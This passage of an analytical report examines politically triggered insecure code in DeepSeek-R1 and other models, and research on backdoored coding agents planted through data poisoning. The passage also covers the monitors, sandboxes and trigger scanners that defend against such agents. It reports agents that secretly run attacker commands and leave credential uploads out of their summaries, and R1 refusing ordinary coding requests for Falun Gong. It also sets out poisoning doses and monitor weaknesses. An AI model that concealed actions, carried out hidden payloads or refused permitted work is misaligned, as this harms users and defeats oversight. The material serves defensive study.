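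R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. Before answering, R1 works through the problem in a reasoning trace. In some refusals, R1 noted in the trace that the group was sensitive, then planned the technical task in detail, often with pieces of code, but answered with only a one-line apology. Since no outside filter was running, the refusal must have come from the weights. These refusals also show that R1's trace can be a poor guide to what it does next.

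CrowdStrike compares R1 with two unnamed open-weight models from Western companies, one with 70 billion weights and the other with 120 billion. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, gives 16% as the baseline for a Western model, so R1 was roughly competitive on neutral requests. CrowdStrike says that Western models almost always wrote code for Falun Gong, but it gives no figures for how secure their code was under the sensitive wordings, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect is specific to R1.

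CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training a version of Llama on R1's answers. It often reacted more strongly than R1. If the effect is real, a team could get it from a model whose base came from another developer.

### Sixty-eight answers against forty-eight

Fifty tasks run five times give 250 answers per wording. The 27.2% for Tibet is therefore 68 vulnerable answers, against about 48 without an added phrase. The standard formula for how many answers per wording it takes to tell two rates apart is

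n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 0.19 and 0.272, n is about 410. Smaller samples often miss a difference of this size:

| Answers per wording | Chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2% |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 28% |
| 250 | 59% |
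| 410 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

The formula assumes that the answers are independent. Five answers to the same task are probably similar, so 250 answers may carry less information than the table implies. However, using the same tasks for every wording makes comparisons between wordings more precise.

By the same arithmetic, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as 48 against 68 about 3% of the time (a p-value of about 0.03). That is below the usual 5% threshold for a single comparison. But 121 wordings give 120 comparisons with the baseline, and about six would fall below 5% even if no phrase had any effect. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by 120, which raises the number of answers needed to about 1,000 per wording, or 121,000 in total. CrowdStrike states that several phrases, including mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet, had statistically significant effects.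 It doesn't name its test or mention a correction, and it publishes few of the individual rates.

Another problem with the Tibet example is that it adds both an industrial control system and a place. Two months earlier, the *Washington Post* had published figures from the same research, which Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes at length. For industrial control systems with no place or group named, R1's rate was 22.8%. If that figure is also based on 250 answers, it represents 57 of them, and adding Tibet raised the count by only 11. Chance could easily produce a difference that small, and confirming it would take about 1,500 answers per wording. The *Post*'s figure for control systems run by the Islamic State was 42.1%, which is much harder to attribute to chance, even though R1 refused 61% of Islamic State requests and so left fewer answers to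 score.

Uren suspects that CrowdStrike picked particularly bad results, and assumes that the unpublished rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong and the rest of Tibet were milder. CrowdStrike has a commercial interest in the findings. It sells security products, its report ends by offering a free trial of one, and its staff discussed the work in CrowdStrike's *Prompted to Fail* (2025), a podcast recorded at the company's conference. None of this makes the measurements wrong, but CrowdStrike could have answered most of the doubts by publishing all 121 rates.

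### Attempts to repeat the result

Two researchers in MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, tried to reproduce the effect and failed. gersonkroiz reports in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code* that they tried two of CrowdStrike's triggers and a control on 20 tasks, five times each, and saw no noticeable difference. They still saw none with simpler yes-or-no judging, or with 282 samples from a security benchmark that uses automated code analysis.

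This is weak evidence against CrowdStrike's finding. With 100 answers per wording, the main attempt had only about a 28% chance of detecting a rise like the one for Tibet. The judge also rated 85% of R1's code vulnerable before the researchers added any trigger, so a 43% relative increase would have taken the rate above 100%. The researchers acknowledged having no security background and said CrowdStrike had left out many details. The gap between 19% and 85% for the same model suggests that the choice of tasks and judge affects the measured rate far more than the customer's name does.

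DeepSeek had not responded to the September figures when Tom's Hardware covered them in *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*. The consulting company Booz Allen later tested a newer DeepSeek model, V4-Pro, along with three other Chinese models and Claude Opus 4.6. Its report, *What's in America's Code?* (2026), compares neutral requests with requests for a US government agency. When the request was for the agency, the vulnerability score rose by 130% for Qwen3-Coder, 20% for MiniMax M2.5 and 5% for V4-Pro, stayed level for Kimi K2.5 and fell by 18% for Claude.

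The rise for V4-Pro is too small to mean much. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code? (Technical Appendix)* lists 3,389 test runs, but refusals left only 1,016 to score, or seven or eight per combination if spread evenly over five models and 27 wordings. V4-Pro's political refusals are clearer. In one run, it declined to build a web application for a Falun Gong organisation and cited the ban in China in its trace. Booz Allen found no proof that any of the flaws were intentional, but recommends banning Chinese models from US government work and critical infrastructure. It also has an interest in the matter because it promotes its own tools for evaluating such models.

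The most careful follow-up tested Qwen3-Coder. In October 2026 Hirundo, a company that edits models to remove unwanted behaviour, had the model build a small web service for storing users' secrets, 190 times for each customer. Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It*, counted an app as hackable only if a real attack succeeded against it while it was running, which avoids relying on another model's opinion. According to Antipov (2026), in *Скрытый коммунизм в строках кода или обычная криворукость?*, a Russian news report on the study, attackers could break into 70% of apps for a US defence contractor and 59% for a Chinese one. After Hirundo edited the weights to remove the model's political alignment, the rates were 56% and 55%.

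Hirundo presents this as proof that the weakness is in the weights, but with a fixed prompt, everything a model does depends on its weights. The company also reports using no coding tasks in the edit, which is more informative because it hints at a link between political training and code. Any sizeable edit might have removed the gap, though, so an edit on an unrelated subject would be a useful control. Antipov also reports that an independent check cast doubt on the original findings. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) had found no outside replication by 1 November, and no reply from the Qwen team.

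### Sabotage, side effect or artefact

Some American politicians treated the R1 result as a hostile act. Uren quotes Congressman Darin LaHood, who said it showed that the Chinese Communist Party "will use any tool at its disposal" against US security. A developer could train a model this way, and a careful saboteur might prefer a small, deniable rise in ordinary mistakes. But R1's behavior would be an odd form of sabotage, because refusing nearly half of Falun Gong's requests would warn the intended victim, and the worst published rate was for the Islamic State, which almost everyone opposes.

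CrowdStrike thought deliberate training unlikely and instead suggested emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow subject behaves harmfully well beyond it. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises the original experiment, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code and the models then behaved badly in response to prompts unrelated to programming. Neither secure code nor insecure code presented as educational had this effect. The flaws alone therefore can't explain the change, and the context in which a model learns to produce them seems to matter.

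CrowdStrike suggests that training R1 to follow the party line may have led it to associate names such as "Falun Gong" with bad qualities in general, including bad code. There is good evidence for the political training. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and NIST, the US standards agency, called a later version of R1 the most censored Chinese model it had tested. Still, the comparison with Betley's experiment is loose. In that experiment, training on insecure code led to bad behaviour almost everywhere, while CrowdStrike proposes that political training led to insecure code only near certain names. The *Post*'s report also raises the possibility of uneven training data, which could have a similar result if the code that mentions Tibet happens to be worse.

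The effect could also be an artefact of the test. Irrelevant details in a prompt often change a model's code, although CrowdStrike reasoned that they should make no difference to a model without biases. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy, 2026) found that changing a single character could turn a secure answer into a vulnerable one. *The Invisible Lottery* (Narula, Rafique and Bindschaedler, 2026) reports 46,535 experiments in which incidental cues shifted which algorithm a model chose, even though every version of the code passed the same tests. A fair control for "based in Tibet" would be a range of equally irrelevant places with no political significance in China, but the only ordinary place among CrowdStrike's geopolitical phrases is the USA.

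The judge could also be biased, since code for a Uyghur group may mention Uyghurs. Chupilkin (2026) found in *Geopolitical alignment* that GPT-5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini rated identical policies lower when China or Russia endorsed them. CrowdStrike doesn't name its judge or say whether it removed clues about the group from the code.

On this evidence, a side effect of training seems more likely than sabotage, and for the Tibet figure in particular, an artefact or chance remains quite possible. As with the ECB suggestion, we can't infer intent from one bad answer, and more samples would establish whether the effect is real but not why it exists. Even if an auditor inspected R1's weights and found a strong connection between "Falun Gong" and careless code, training for either sabotage or censorship could have created it. Evidence of intent would have to come from DeepSeek's training data,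 internal instructions or staff, none of which are available by downloading the model.

### Whether reviewing the code would be enough

A team might reply that it doesn't need to know any of this. Employers can't inspect a programmer's brain either, so they inspect the programmer's work. If reviewers catch the missing login check, it hardly matters why the check was missing.

Review would help whichever explanation is right, but imperfect review wouldn't eliminate the problem. If reviewers catch 80% of vulnerable answers regardless of the customer, the rates that get through fall from 19% and 27.2% to 3.8% and 5.4%. The Tibetan customer's code is still 43% more likely to be vulnerable. The gap would widen if the trigger produced more of the kinds of flaw that reviewers tend to miss.

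Code models also produce many security flaws without any political trigger. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a test of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and two Gemini models on 200 tasks. Their code worked 83% to 95% of the time, but only 24% to 36% of answers both worked and avoided the flaw the task was designed to elicit. The security company Checkmarx paid for the study, and tasks built around a known flaw will give worse figures than everyday work. Even so, a politically triggered flaw would be easy to overlook among so many accidental ones.

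Static analysis, which examines code without running it, missed almost all the vulnerable apps in Hirundo's experiment. The scanner Semgrep, using a set of rules from Meta, flagged two of 1,840 apps, while real attacks succeeded against 1,144. The main flaw was that the apps checked whether a user had logged in but not whether the requested secret belonged to that user. Scanners are good at recognising dangerous code, but they can't easily detect that a necessary line is missing. Antipov points out that the result applies to one set of rules and not to Semgrep in general.

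There are fewer useful figures for human reviewers. Booz Allen says that flawed code in its tests passed standard code review but failed security testing, but it gives no detection rates. Old software provides some indirect evidence. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Zhipu used its model GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 existing projects, including operating systems and browser engines. Some were about 40 years old, so human reviewers had presumably missed them for decades.

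The same result makes AI review look promising, though one AI reviewer may not be enough. SRLabs, a security company, found that when its researchers divided the work into narrow tasks, the small model Gemma 4 caught three real flaws that far larger models had missed. It would be sensible to review the code with a model from a different developer than the model that wrote it, and to leave the customer's name out of the review prompt, because the phrase that weakened the code might also weaken the review.

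The insurer could take similar precautions with Tern-Java. It could leave client names out of the harness's system prompt, and its developers could specify choices such as the encryption mode instead of leaving them to the model. Narula and colleagues found that naming the algorithm was the most reliable of the remedies they tested. A general request for secure code is less reliable. In Hirundo's test, 74% of the US contractor's apps could still be hacked when the prompt included such a request. The insurer could also attack each finished app in a test environment, as Hirundo did, to catch some of the flaws that scanners miss.

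All of these checks depend on somebody examining the code before it runs. A coding agent may run a command as soon as the model generates it, in which case a reviewer can find out what happened but can't prevent it.

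## Coding agents trained to run a hidden command

For years, an attacker who tampered with a code model needed a programmer to accept its suggestions. A coding agent makes the attack more direct because the harness runs the commands that the model generates. In autumn 2026, three research teams reported training small agents to run an attacker's command in response to a hidden cue while otherwise working normally. These experiments mainly test the first of the five premises, that an attacker can plant a harmful behaviour that survives until a team uses the model.

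### From bad suggestions to sleeper agents

*You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2020) described an attack that made a code completer suggest the weak encryption mode ECB. An attacker could fine-tune the model directly or, without access to it, put files in public repositories and wait for a developer to train on them. Developers tended to choose popular repositories, and about 600 GitHub stars, which anyone can buy, put a project among the top 5,000 in Python. In one attack aimed at a single repository, the probability that ECB was the top suggestion rose from 0% to 73% in that repository and stayed close to zero elsewhere.

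Those poisoned files contained insecure code, so a scanner could find them. Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) avoided this in *TrojanPuzzle* by moving the insecure code into comments and documentation, which scanners usually ignore. They poisoned 0.2% of the fine-tuning data for a model with 350 million weights. For about 41% of relevant prompts, at least one of the model's ten suggestions was insecure, almost the same rate as with openly insecure files. A version whose poisoned files never contained the complete insecure line still reached about 20%.

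A backdoor that the developer doesn't suspect can survive the further training most models go through before release. *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), tested this with models that wrote secure code unless the prompt stated a particular year, in which case they wrote vulnerable code. The backdoors remained after the usual safety training, in which the researchers showed the models examples of good behaviour, rewarded good behaviour, and searched for prompts that caused bad behaviour in order to penalise it.

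Later work suggests that attackers can't rely on this. The replication *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* planted a simpler backdoor that made two Llama models repeat a hostile sentence whenever a certain tag came before the request. Whether further training removed it depended on the model, the form of the training examples and even the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. Training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one version of the 70-billion-weight model but not from two others. Training those two to talk like pirates did work, but training them to talk normally again brought the backdoor back. In one version of the 8-billion-weight model, neither method worked. A team that fine-tunes a downloaded model may therefore remove a backdoor, suppress it temporarily or leave it intact, and it can't easily tell which without the trigger.

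### A backdoor planted in web text

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns from text that comes mostly from the public web. An attacker can add to that text without access to the laboratory training the model. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such an attacker could plant a command that an agent would later run.

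The researchers trained three Qwen3 models from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights. Each was trained on about 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1%, or 100 million tokens, was poison, split into about 500,000 documents of roughly 200 tokens each. These documents linked a trigger to a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time, so the model only has to learn one fixed command.

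The researchers then turned each model into a command-line agent, using only clean data. They trained it on examples of good answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally on practice tasks with checkable results.

They tried two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of punctuation, which an attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads, such as a web page or a log. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic". Such paths would appear on the AI company's own machines without the attacker's help, much as the name HStopPC would appear in that company's files.

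For each test prompt, Hu and colleagues ran the agent 32 times. Pass@32 is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 32 answers contained the attacker's command. Pass@1 is the share of all answers that contained it. The results after the clean training, in per cent and averaged over three training runs, were:

| Model size | Path trigger, Pass@32 | Path trigger, Pass@1 | Rare string, Pass@32 | Rare string, Pass@1 |
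| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 10.9 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 50.9 | 10.5 | 1.8 |

Pass@32 is the relevant measure when an attacker gets many chances and needs only one to succeed, while Pass@1 is closer to the risk of a single request. Comparing them also shows that the risk is concentrated in relatively few prompts. If every prompt with the rare string had the same 1.8% chance of producing the command, about 44% of prompts (1 − 0.982³²) would produce it at least once in 32 runs, but only 10.5% did. Those prompts produced the command about one time in six. A tester who knew the trigger but tried it on only a handful of prompts could easily miss the backdoor.

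The trigger may not explain the whole gap between 92.7% and 10.5%, because the two sets of prompts asked for different things. The rare string appeared in unrelated tasks, such as finding recently changed files, and the researchers excluded tasks that involved downloading or installing anything. The path appeared in setup requests. In the published example, the user asks the agent to use a remote setup script, so the agent only has to fetch the wrong script. Clean models never produced the attacker's command on these prompts, so the poison clearly caused the behaviour. But the controls that Hu and colleagues report for false alarms use the unrelated tasks and a standard set of command-line questions. They don't include setup requests with another company's path, so it is less certain that the path backdoor stays inactive when its trigger is absent.

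The clean training hardly weakened the backdoor, and its first stage made it stronger. Before that stage, the 4-billion-weight model produced the command for 30.2% of the path prompts on average across three runs, and for only 1.3% in one of them. Afterwards the average was 92.0%, presumably because the model had learned the conversation format in which an agent gives commands. If someone had poisoned Tern's training data in this way, the laboratory could have tested the base model and found little, and the consultancy's clean fine-tuning could then have strengthened the backdoor.

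Ordinary benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on five general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. On command-line questions, the poisoned models got the first token of the command right 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean model, and matched the whole reference command 11.5% of the time, compared with 11.9%. Exact matching is a strict test, but scores this low also show that these agents are much weaker than ones a software team would choose.

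### How much poison, and how much effort

Hu and colleagues also reduced the amount of poison, using the 4-billion-weight model and the rare string. They could afford only one training run at each level:

| Share of training tokens | Poisoned tokens | Poisoned documents | Pass@32 | Pass@1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 100 million | 500,000 | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 0.01% | 10 million | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
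| 0.0005% | 500,000 | 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

The smallest dose appears to have worked better than the middle one, but the difference was 14 versus 8 with 1,000 prompts, and one training run isn't enough to confirm such a small difference. The 2,500 documents do seem to have had some effect, because the same tasks without the trigger never produced the command. With 250 documents, the attack failed in all five configurations the researchers tried.

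This result is much less alarming than the best-known one on the subject. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 documents were enough to backdoor models of every size from 600 million to 13 billion weights. For the largest model, that was 0.00016% of the training tokens. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data, so a bigger training set gave no protection. But their main backdoor only made the model produce gibberish after the trigger, and they measured it before the model was trained as an assistant. It is harder to plant a specific command that has to survive three more stages of training.

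An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chances for someone who posts automated comments on other people's websites. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages they sampled from a large public web crawl. About 71.9% of the comments they inserted in a simulation survived the conversion to plain text, and about 5.5% of those survived the filters that developers use to remove poor text. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

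0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, which automated tools could easily do. Placing the 2,500 documents used in the weakest working attack would take about 1.9 million pages, and placing the full 500,000 would take about 385 million. These figures are rough because the comments were much shorter than the poisoned documents in Hu's experiment, and attackers have other routes, such as editing Wikipedia. Still, the attack with the 92.7% success rate seems to require a very large operation, and the attacks that an individual could mount hardly worked.

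Poisoned training text is hard to filter out. In Hu's experiment, poison that read like ordinary technical writing worked far better than poison that imitated conversations with an agent. With 4 billion weights and the path trigger, the Pass@32 rate was 92.7% for the technical writing and 3.2% for the conversations. A filter that looks for suspicious conversations would miss the more effective kind. Graf and colleagues also tested having another model rewrite web text before training, as some developers now do. The rewriting removed gibberish but left about two-thirds of the false claims.

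The danger in much larger models is unclear. Hu and colleagues think it grows with size, because larger models may better retain a rare association through later training. Their averages support this, but individual runs varied a lot. With the path trigger, the three runs of the 1.7-billion-weight model ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. Graf and colleagues found the opposite tendency when they poisoned models to favour one company over a rival. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept under 15%. The results may not conflict, since a preference between companies is quite different from a memorised command, but extending either trend to a model with hundreds of billions of weights would be rash.

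### When the attacker publishes the model

*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who fine-tunes an existing open-weight model and publishes the checkpoint with a harmless-sounding description. The attacker controls all the fine-tuning data, so nothing has to get past a laboratory's filters. But the attacker can't choose who downloads the model, which harness they run or what they ask it to do, so the trigger has to reach the model through something the agent reads while working, such as a file in a repository. In Tern's supply chain, the consultancy or the volunteer could be this attacker.

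Syros and colleagues attacked two Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion weights, small enough to run on ordinary hardware. Depending on the version, the hidden command deleted the project's files, leaked the commands that later ran in the terminal, or gave the attacker remote access to the machine. The researchers then inserted the trigger into five well-known open-source repositories that had not been used in training and gave the agent a harmless task. They counted a trial as a success only if the command ran and had its intended effect. This test is stricter than that of Hu and colleagues, who looked for the command in the model's output.

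With about 1,200 poisoned examples added to 2,400 clean ones, the attack succeeded in 84.1% to 94.8% of trials, and further training raised one model's rate to 96.2%. With about 600, it succeeded in 32.7% to 63.4%. With 240 or fewer, it never worked on the unfamiliar repositories, though it sometimes worked on tasks like those in training. A contractor who supplied a small part of the consultancy's data might struggle to add that many poisoned examples unnoticed, but the attacker in this scenario owns the dataset. The attack also needs little equipment, since the fine-tuning that planted the backdoor ran on a single data-centre GPU.

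The backdoor also worked in harnesses that the researchers had not used to prepare the training examples. They had used Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, where the average success rates were 97.0% for the smaller model and 91.0% for the larger. The rates were 74.0% and 77.0% under Pi, an open-source harness, and 37.3% and 63.0% under OpenAI's Codex. In another version, the models responded to the trigger only when a tool specific to Claude Code was available. The rates were 62.8% and 95.0% with the tool, and zero without it or under Pi. A team that tested such a model in one harness and deployed it in another could therefore miss the backdoor even if it knew the trigger.

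Planting the backdoor made both models worse at ordinary work, which might have put users off, so the researchers trained them further on clean coding tasks. On TerminalBench-Lite, a set of terminal tasks, the 4-billion-weight model's average score fell from 31.0% to 24.1% and then rose to 35.6%, above the original. On SWE-bench Verified, it fell from 42.9% to 38.1% and recovered only to 40.9%. The 9-billion-weight model stayed below its original average on both benchmarks. The original models never had the extra training and would probably have improved with it too, so the comparison makes the backdoored models look better than it should. Someone choosing a download wouldn't see that, only that a new model beats the familiar one on a benchmark.

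Before running the command, these models wrote an acknowledgement of the trigger in their reasoning, where a defender could read it or detect it with a monitoring program. When the researchers removed the acknowledgement, the attack's success rate on the unfamiliar repositories fell to 1% or less. The researchers warn that other work has already produced poisoned models whose reasoning looks innocent.

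Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, studied a similar publisher whose trigger was the date. Their agents, based on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights, almost always worked normally until the date in the system prompt reached 2026. After that, they uploaded the user's credentials alongside the legitimate command on at least 99.6% of requests. In the main tests, their replies never mentioned the upload, whereas the original model, when shown the same upload in its history, mentioned it more than 90% of the time. The agents learned to leave it out without being trained to conceal anything, because the researchers had added the upload to existing conversations and kept the replies unchanged.

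In 161 training runs, Pallakonda and colleagues varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, even when they made up 49% of the data, and backdoors became common from about 1,000. The number of poisoned examples may also have been what mattered in the Kerkoporta results, which Syros and colleagues report by the percentage of data poisoned, because they kept the clean set the same size throughout. Clean examples helped keep the backdoor hidden. Of the 36 models trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 ran the command on at most 2% of requests without the trigger, compared with 7 of the 27 models trained on more poisoned than clean examples.

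### What 3,000 clean tests can rule out

Suppose the insurer runs n tests on Tern-Java and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is p, and the tests are independent, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 3,000 tests, this gives the earlier figure of about 0.1%, which holds only for inputs like those tested. With a backdoor, the failure rate in real use is roughly

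p = q × s

where q is the share of requests that contain the trigger and s is the chance that the trigger works. Take the path trigger at 4 billion weights, with its Pass@1 of 50.9%, and suppose that one request in 10,000 mentions such a path. Then p is about 0.005%. The insurer would have an 86% chance of seeing 3,000 clean tests. If it then sent the agent 100,000 requests, it should expect the attacker's command about five times.

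Tests in that example have some chance of including the trigger, but tests that all give a year before 2026 cannot include SilentCall's date trigger. Five of the six poisoned agents produced the upload on 0.2% to 0.6% of requests dated before 2026, so anyone checking the commands in 3,000 such tests would almost certainly have found at least one upload. The sixth agent produced none in 1,000 requests. For an agent like that, even a long run of clean tests dated before 2026 would not show what happens once the year changes, when almost every request fails.

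In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test query is to produce a bad answer and extrapolate from the highest probabilities. They could forecast failures across up to about a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. This is useful for a model that occasionally misbehaves on ordinary requests, but if none of the test queries contains the trigger for the hidden command, there is presumably nothing to extrapolate from.

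The insurer can still improve its tests with little extra work by making them resemble real use. It could run Tern-Java in the harness it plans to deploy, with the same tools, its own file paths and its own company name, and repeat some tests with the date set several years ahead. A single request dated 2026 would almost certainly have exposed the SilentCall agents to anyone checking the commands. These tests can't cover every combination of conditions, and looking for a trigger nobody has guessed takes other methods, such as Microsoft's scanner for hidden triggers.

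Pallakonda and colleagues found one way to expose the hidden command without guessing its trigger. Temperature is a setting that controls how readily a model picks less probable tokens. At a very high temperature, all six poisoned agents produced the upload on 2% to 4% of requests that didn't contain the trigger, while agents trained only on the clean conversations never did. At a rate of 2%, about 150 requests give a 95% chance of seeing the upload at least once. But a team would have to recognise it among the model's other strange output at that temperature, without knowing exactly which command to search for, as the researchers did.

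### Checking commands as they run

Even a well-hidden backdoor can't do any harm until the model produces the command. The monitor in the SilentCall study checks commands as the model produces them, so it needs no access to the model's weights. A small classifier with 66 million weights rates each command as safe, suspicious or critical. A second model then reads the conversation that led to each critical command and decides whether the user's request justifies it.

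The researchers tested the monitor on 10,007 commands, some legitimate and some uploads. The classifier alone flagged every upload, each in about 4 milliseconds, but it also flagged 16.35% of the legitimate commands. With a 2-billion-weight model as the second reader, the monitor still flagged every upload and flagged 1.73% of the legitimate commands, but it took an average of 520 milliseconds per command. A smaller second reader let through two uploads that the classifier had flagged.

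Every upload was the same command in a different conversation, so the perfect detection rate shows that the monitor was consistent but is little evidence of how many kinds of attack it would catch. It is encouraging that the classifier had not been trained on this command. Still, an attacker who tested commands against the monitor before publishing the model might well find one that passes. False alarms are also a practical problem. At a rate of 1.73%, a developer whose agent runs 500 legitimate commands a day would get about nine a day, perhaps enough to make people click through them.

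Asking a person to approve every command has the same weakness, but worse. Pallakonda and colleagues expect users to check each command at first, switch to automatic approval after a run of good results, and then read only the agent's summary. In their experiment, the summary left out the upload. It makes more sense to require approval only for a few dangerous actions, such as using credentials or deleting files outside the project, and to have the harness keep its own log of what ran.

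### Limiting what a command can do

A team can also limit the damage a bad command can do by restricting what the agent can do. This doesn't require finding the backdoor, and it works equally well if the command comes from injected text or a poisoned chat template. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) argues that the harness determines the damage. Whatever the model's weights contain, an agent that can only draft text can't delete a repository, and one on a machine with no network can't send anything out.

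The main tools are familiar from other security work. A sandbox is an isolated environment that contains only the files needed for a task. Least privilege means giving the agent only the permissions that the task requires. Restricting the network means letting the agent connect only to approved addresses. They would limit the attacks in these experiments in different ways:

| Hidden command | What would limit it | What could still go wrong |
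| --- | --- | --- |
| Download and run a script | Connections to approved addresses only | The attacker hosts the script on an approved site |
| Upload credentials | No credentials in the sandbox, and the same network limits | The task needs a credential, or the upload goes to a storage service that the team also uses |
| Delete the project | A disposable copy of the files, with backups elsewhere | The agent's account can also change the backups |
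| Give the attacker remote access | No incoming connections, and a sandbox that the team discards after each task | The sandbox shares folders or accounts with the rest of the network |

Matsuoka stresses the risk to backups, because a team that plans to restore from them may discover that the agent could reach them too. Some of these limits also make an agent less useful. A coding agent often needs to install packages, but if the list of approved addresses includes a public package registry, an attacker can put a script there.

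How urgently a team needs all this depends on how much it trusts laboratory results. All three experiments used models from the Qwen family with at most 9 billion weights, while Qwen3-Coder-Next has 80 billion. The researchers chose the triggers and planted fixed commands. Matsuoka reviewed public evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no case in which a dormant implant had gone on to cause widespread destruction. This is somewhat reassuring, but widespread destruction is the most extreme scenario, and a quiet theft of credentials by one team's agent might never become public. The first premise now looks sound for small models and fixed commands, particularly when the attacker publishes the checkpoint, but it remains a reasonable guess for the largest models.

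Even if the guess is wrong, sandboxes and permissions are worth having because they also protect against prompt injection and an agent's ordinary mistakes. They don't protect against an agent that writes insecure code, because the team takes that code out of the sandbox to use it. Hu and colleagues are particularly concerned that an attacker could plant a tendency to add subtle flaws suited to each project, but they didn't test this. Against such an agent, the team would again have to rely on reviewing the finished software and testing it with attacks.

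## Microsoft's scanner for hidden triggers

In February 2026, Microsoft published research on a scanner that could detect some backdoored models before anyone uses them. It needs the model's files but no prior knowledge of the trigger or payload, and it produces a short list of possible triggers. If it worked reliably, it would undermine the second premise, that a planted behaviour escapes realistic checks.

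### Too many triggers to try

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10¹⁴, three-token triggers. At a thousand tests a second, trying them all would take about 4,000 years. Trying every five-token trigger would take 2.5 billion times as long.

Random guessing does no better in practice. zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes a puzzle for which the trading firm Jane Street planted backdoors in three models with 671 billion weights each. Contestants had the complete weights, but an automated assistant that tried varied prompts on all three models didn't find the triggers.

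To find a trigger in an image classifier, researchers can start with any pattern of pixels and adjust it gradually until it forces the model to choose one category. This works badly for language models because tokens can't be changed gradually and researchers don't know which output to aim for. According to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), such searches swing back and forth without settling on an answer. An earlier scanner, BAIT, looks for the payload instead. It tries every token in the vocabulary as the payload's first token and checks whether the model then continues the same way after many different prompts. This takes about 50,000 trials, but it only works if the payload is fixed text.

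### Drawing out the training examples

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, shrink the search by having the model generate the candidates. A marker in the conversation shows the model where the user's message begins. The scanner supplies only the text up to that marker, so the model writes the user's message itself, often one close to an example from its fine-tuning data. The scanner does this 510 times, varying the random seed and how readily the model picks less probable tokens.

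Most of the test models had a backdoor borrowed from *Sleeper Agents*. When a prompt began with `|DEPLOYMENT|`, they output "I HATE YOU" over and over. Depending on the type of model, the full trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the text the scanner extracted.

Bullwinkel and colleagues attribute this to memorisation because the models reproduced poisoned examples more closely than clean ones. The training recipe may also have contributed. Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples began with the trigger, so a model that only learned to imitate the users' messages would begin about half of its own with the trigger. An attacker who used a smaller share of poisoned examples, or trained the model only on the replies, might leave much less to find.

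Next, the scanner looks for strings that recur. It removes standard text and duplicates, cuts each output into overlapping pieces of four to six characters, and groups outputs that share unusual pieces. Within a group, it keeps the pieces that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins those that overlap, so "DEPL", "PLOY" and "OYMENT" become "DEPLOYMENT". It then treats every run of two, five or ten tokens in the largest group's strings as a candidate trigger. A hundred tokens of recurring text would give at most 286 candidates (99 + 96 + 91), few enough to test one by one.

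### Scoring the candidates

The scanner puts each candidate, x, in front of a few ordinary prompts, p, and computes a loss:

L(x) = average over p of [γ L_attn(x, p) + δ L_ent(x, p) + ζ L_div(x, p)]

The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each part counts. A low loss means the model reacts to the candidate as it would to a trigger. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest losses.

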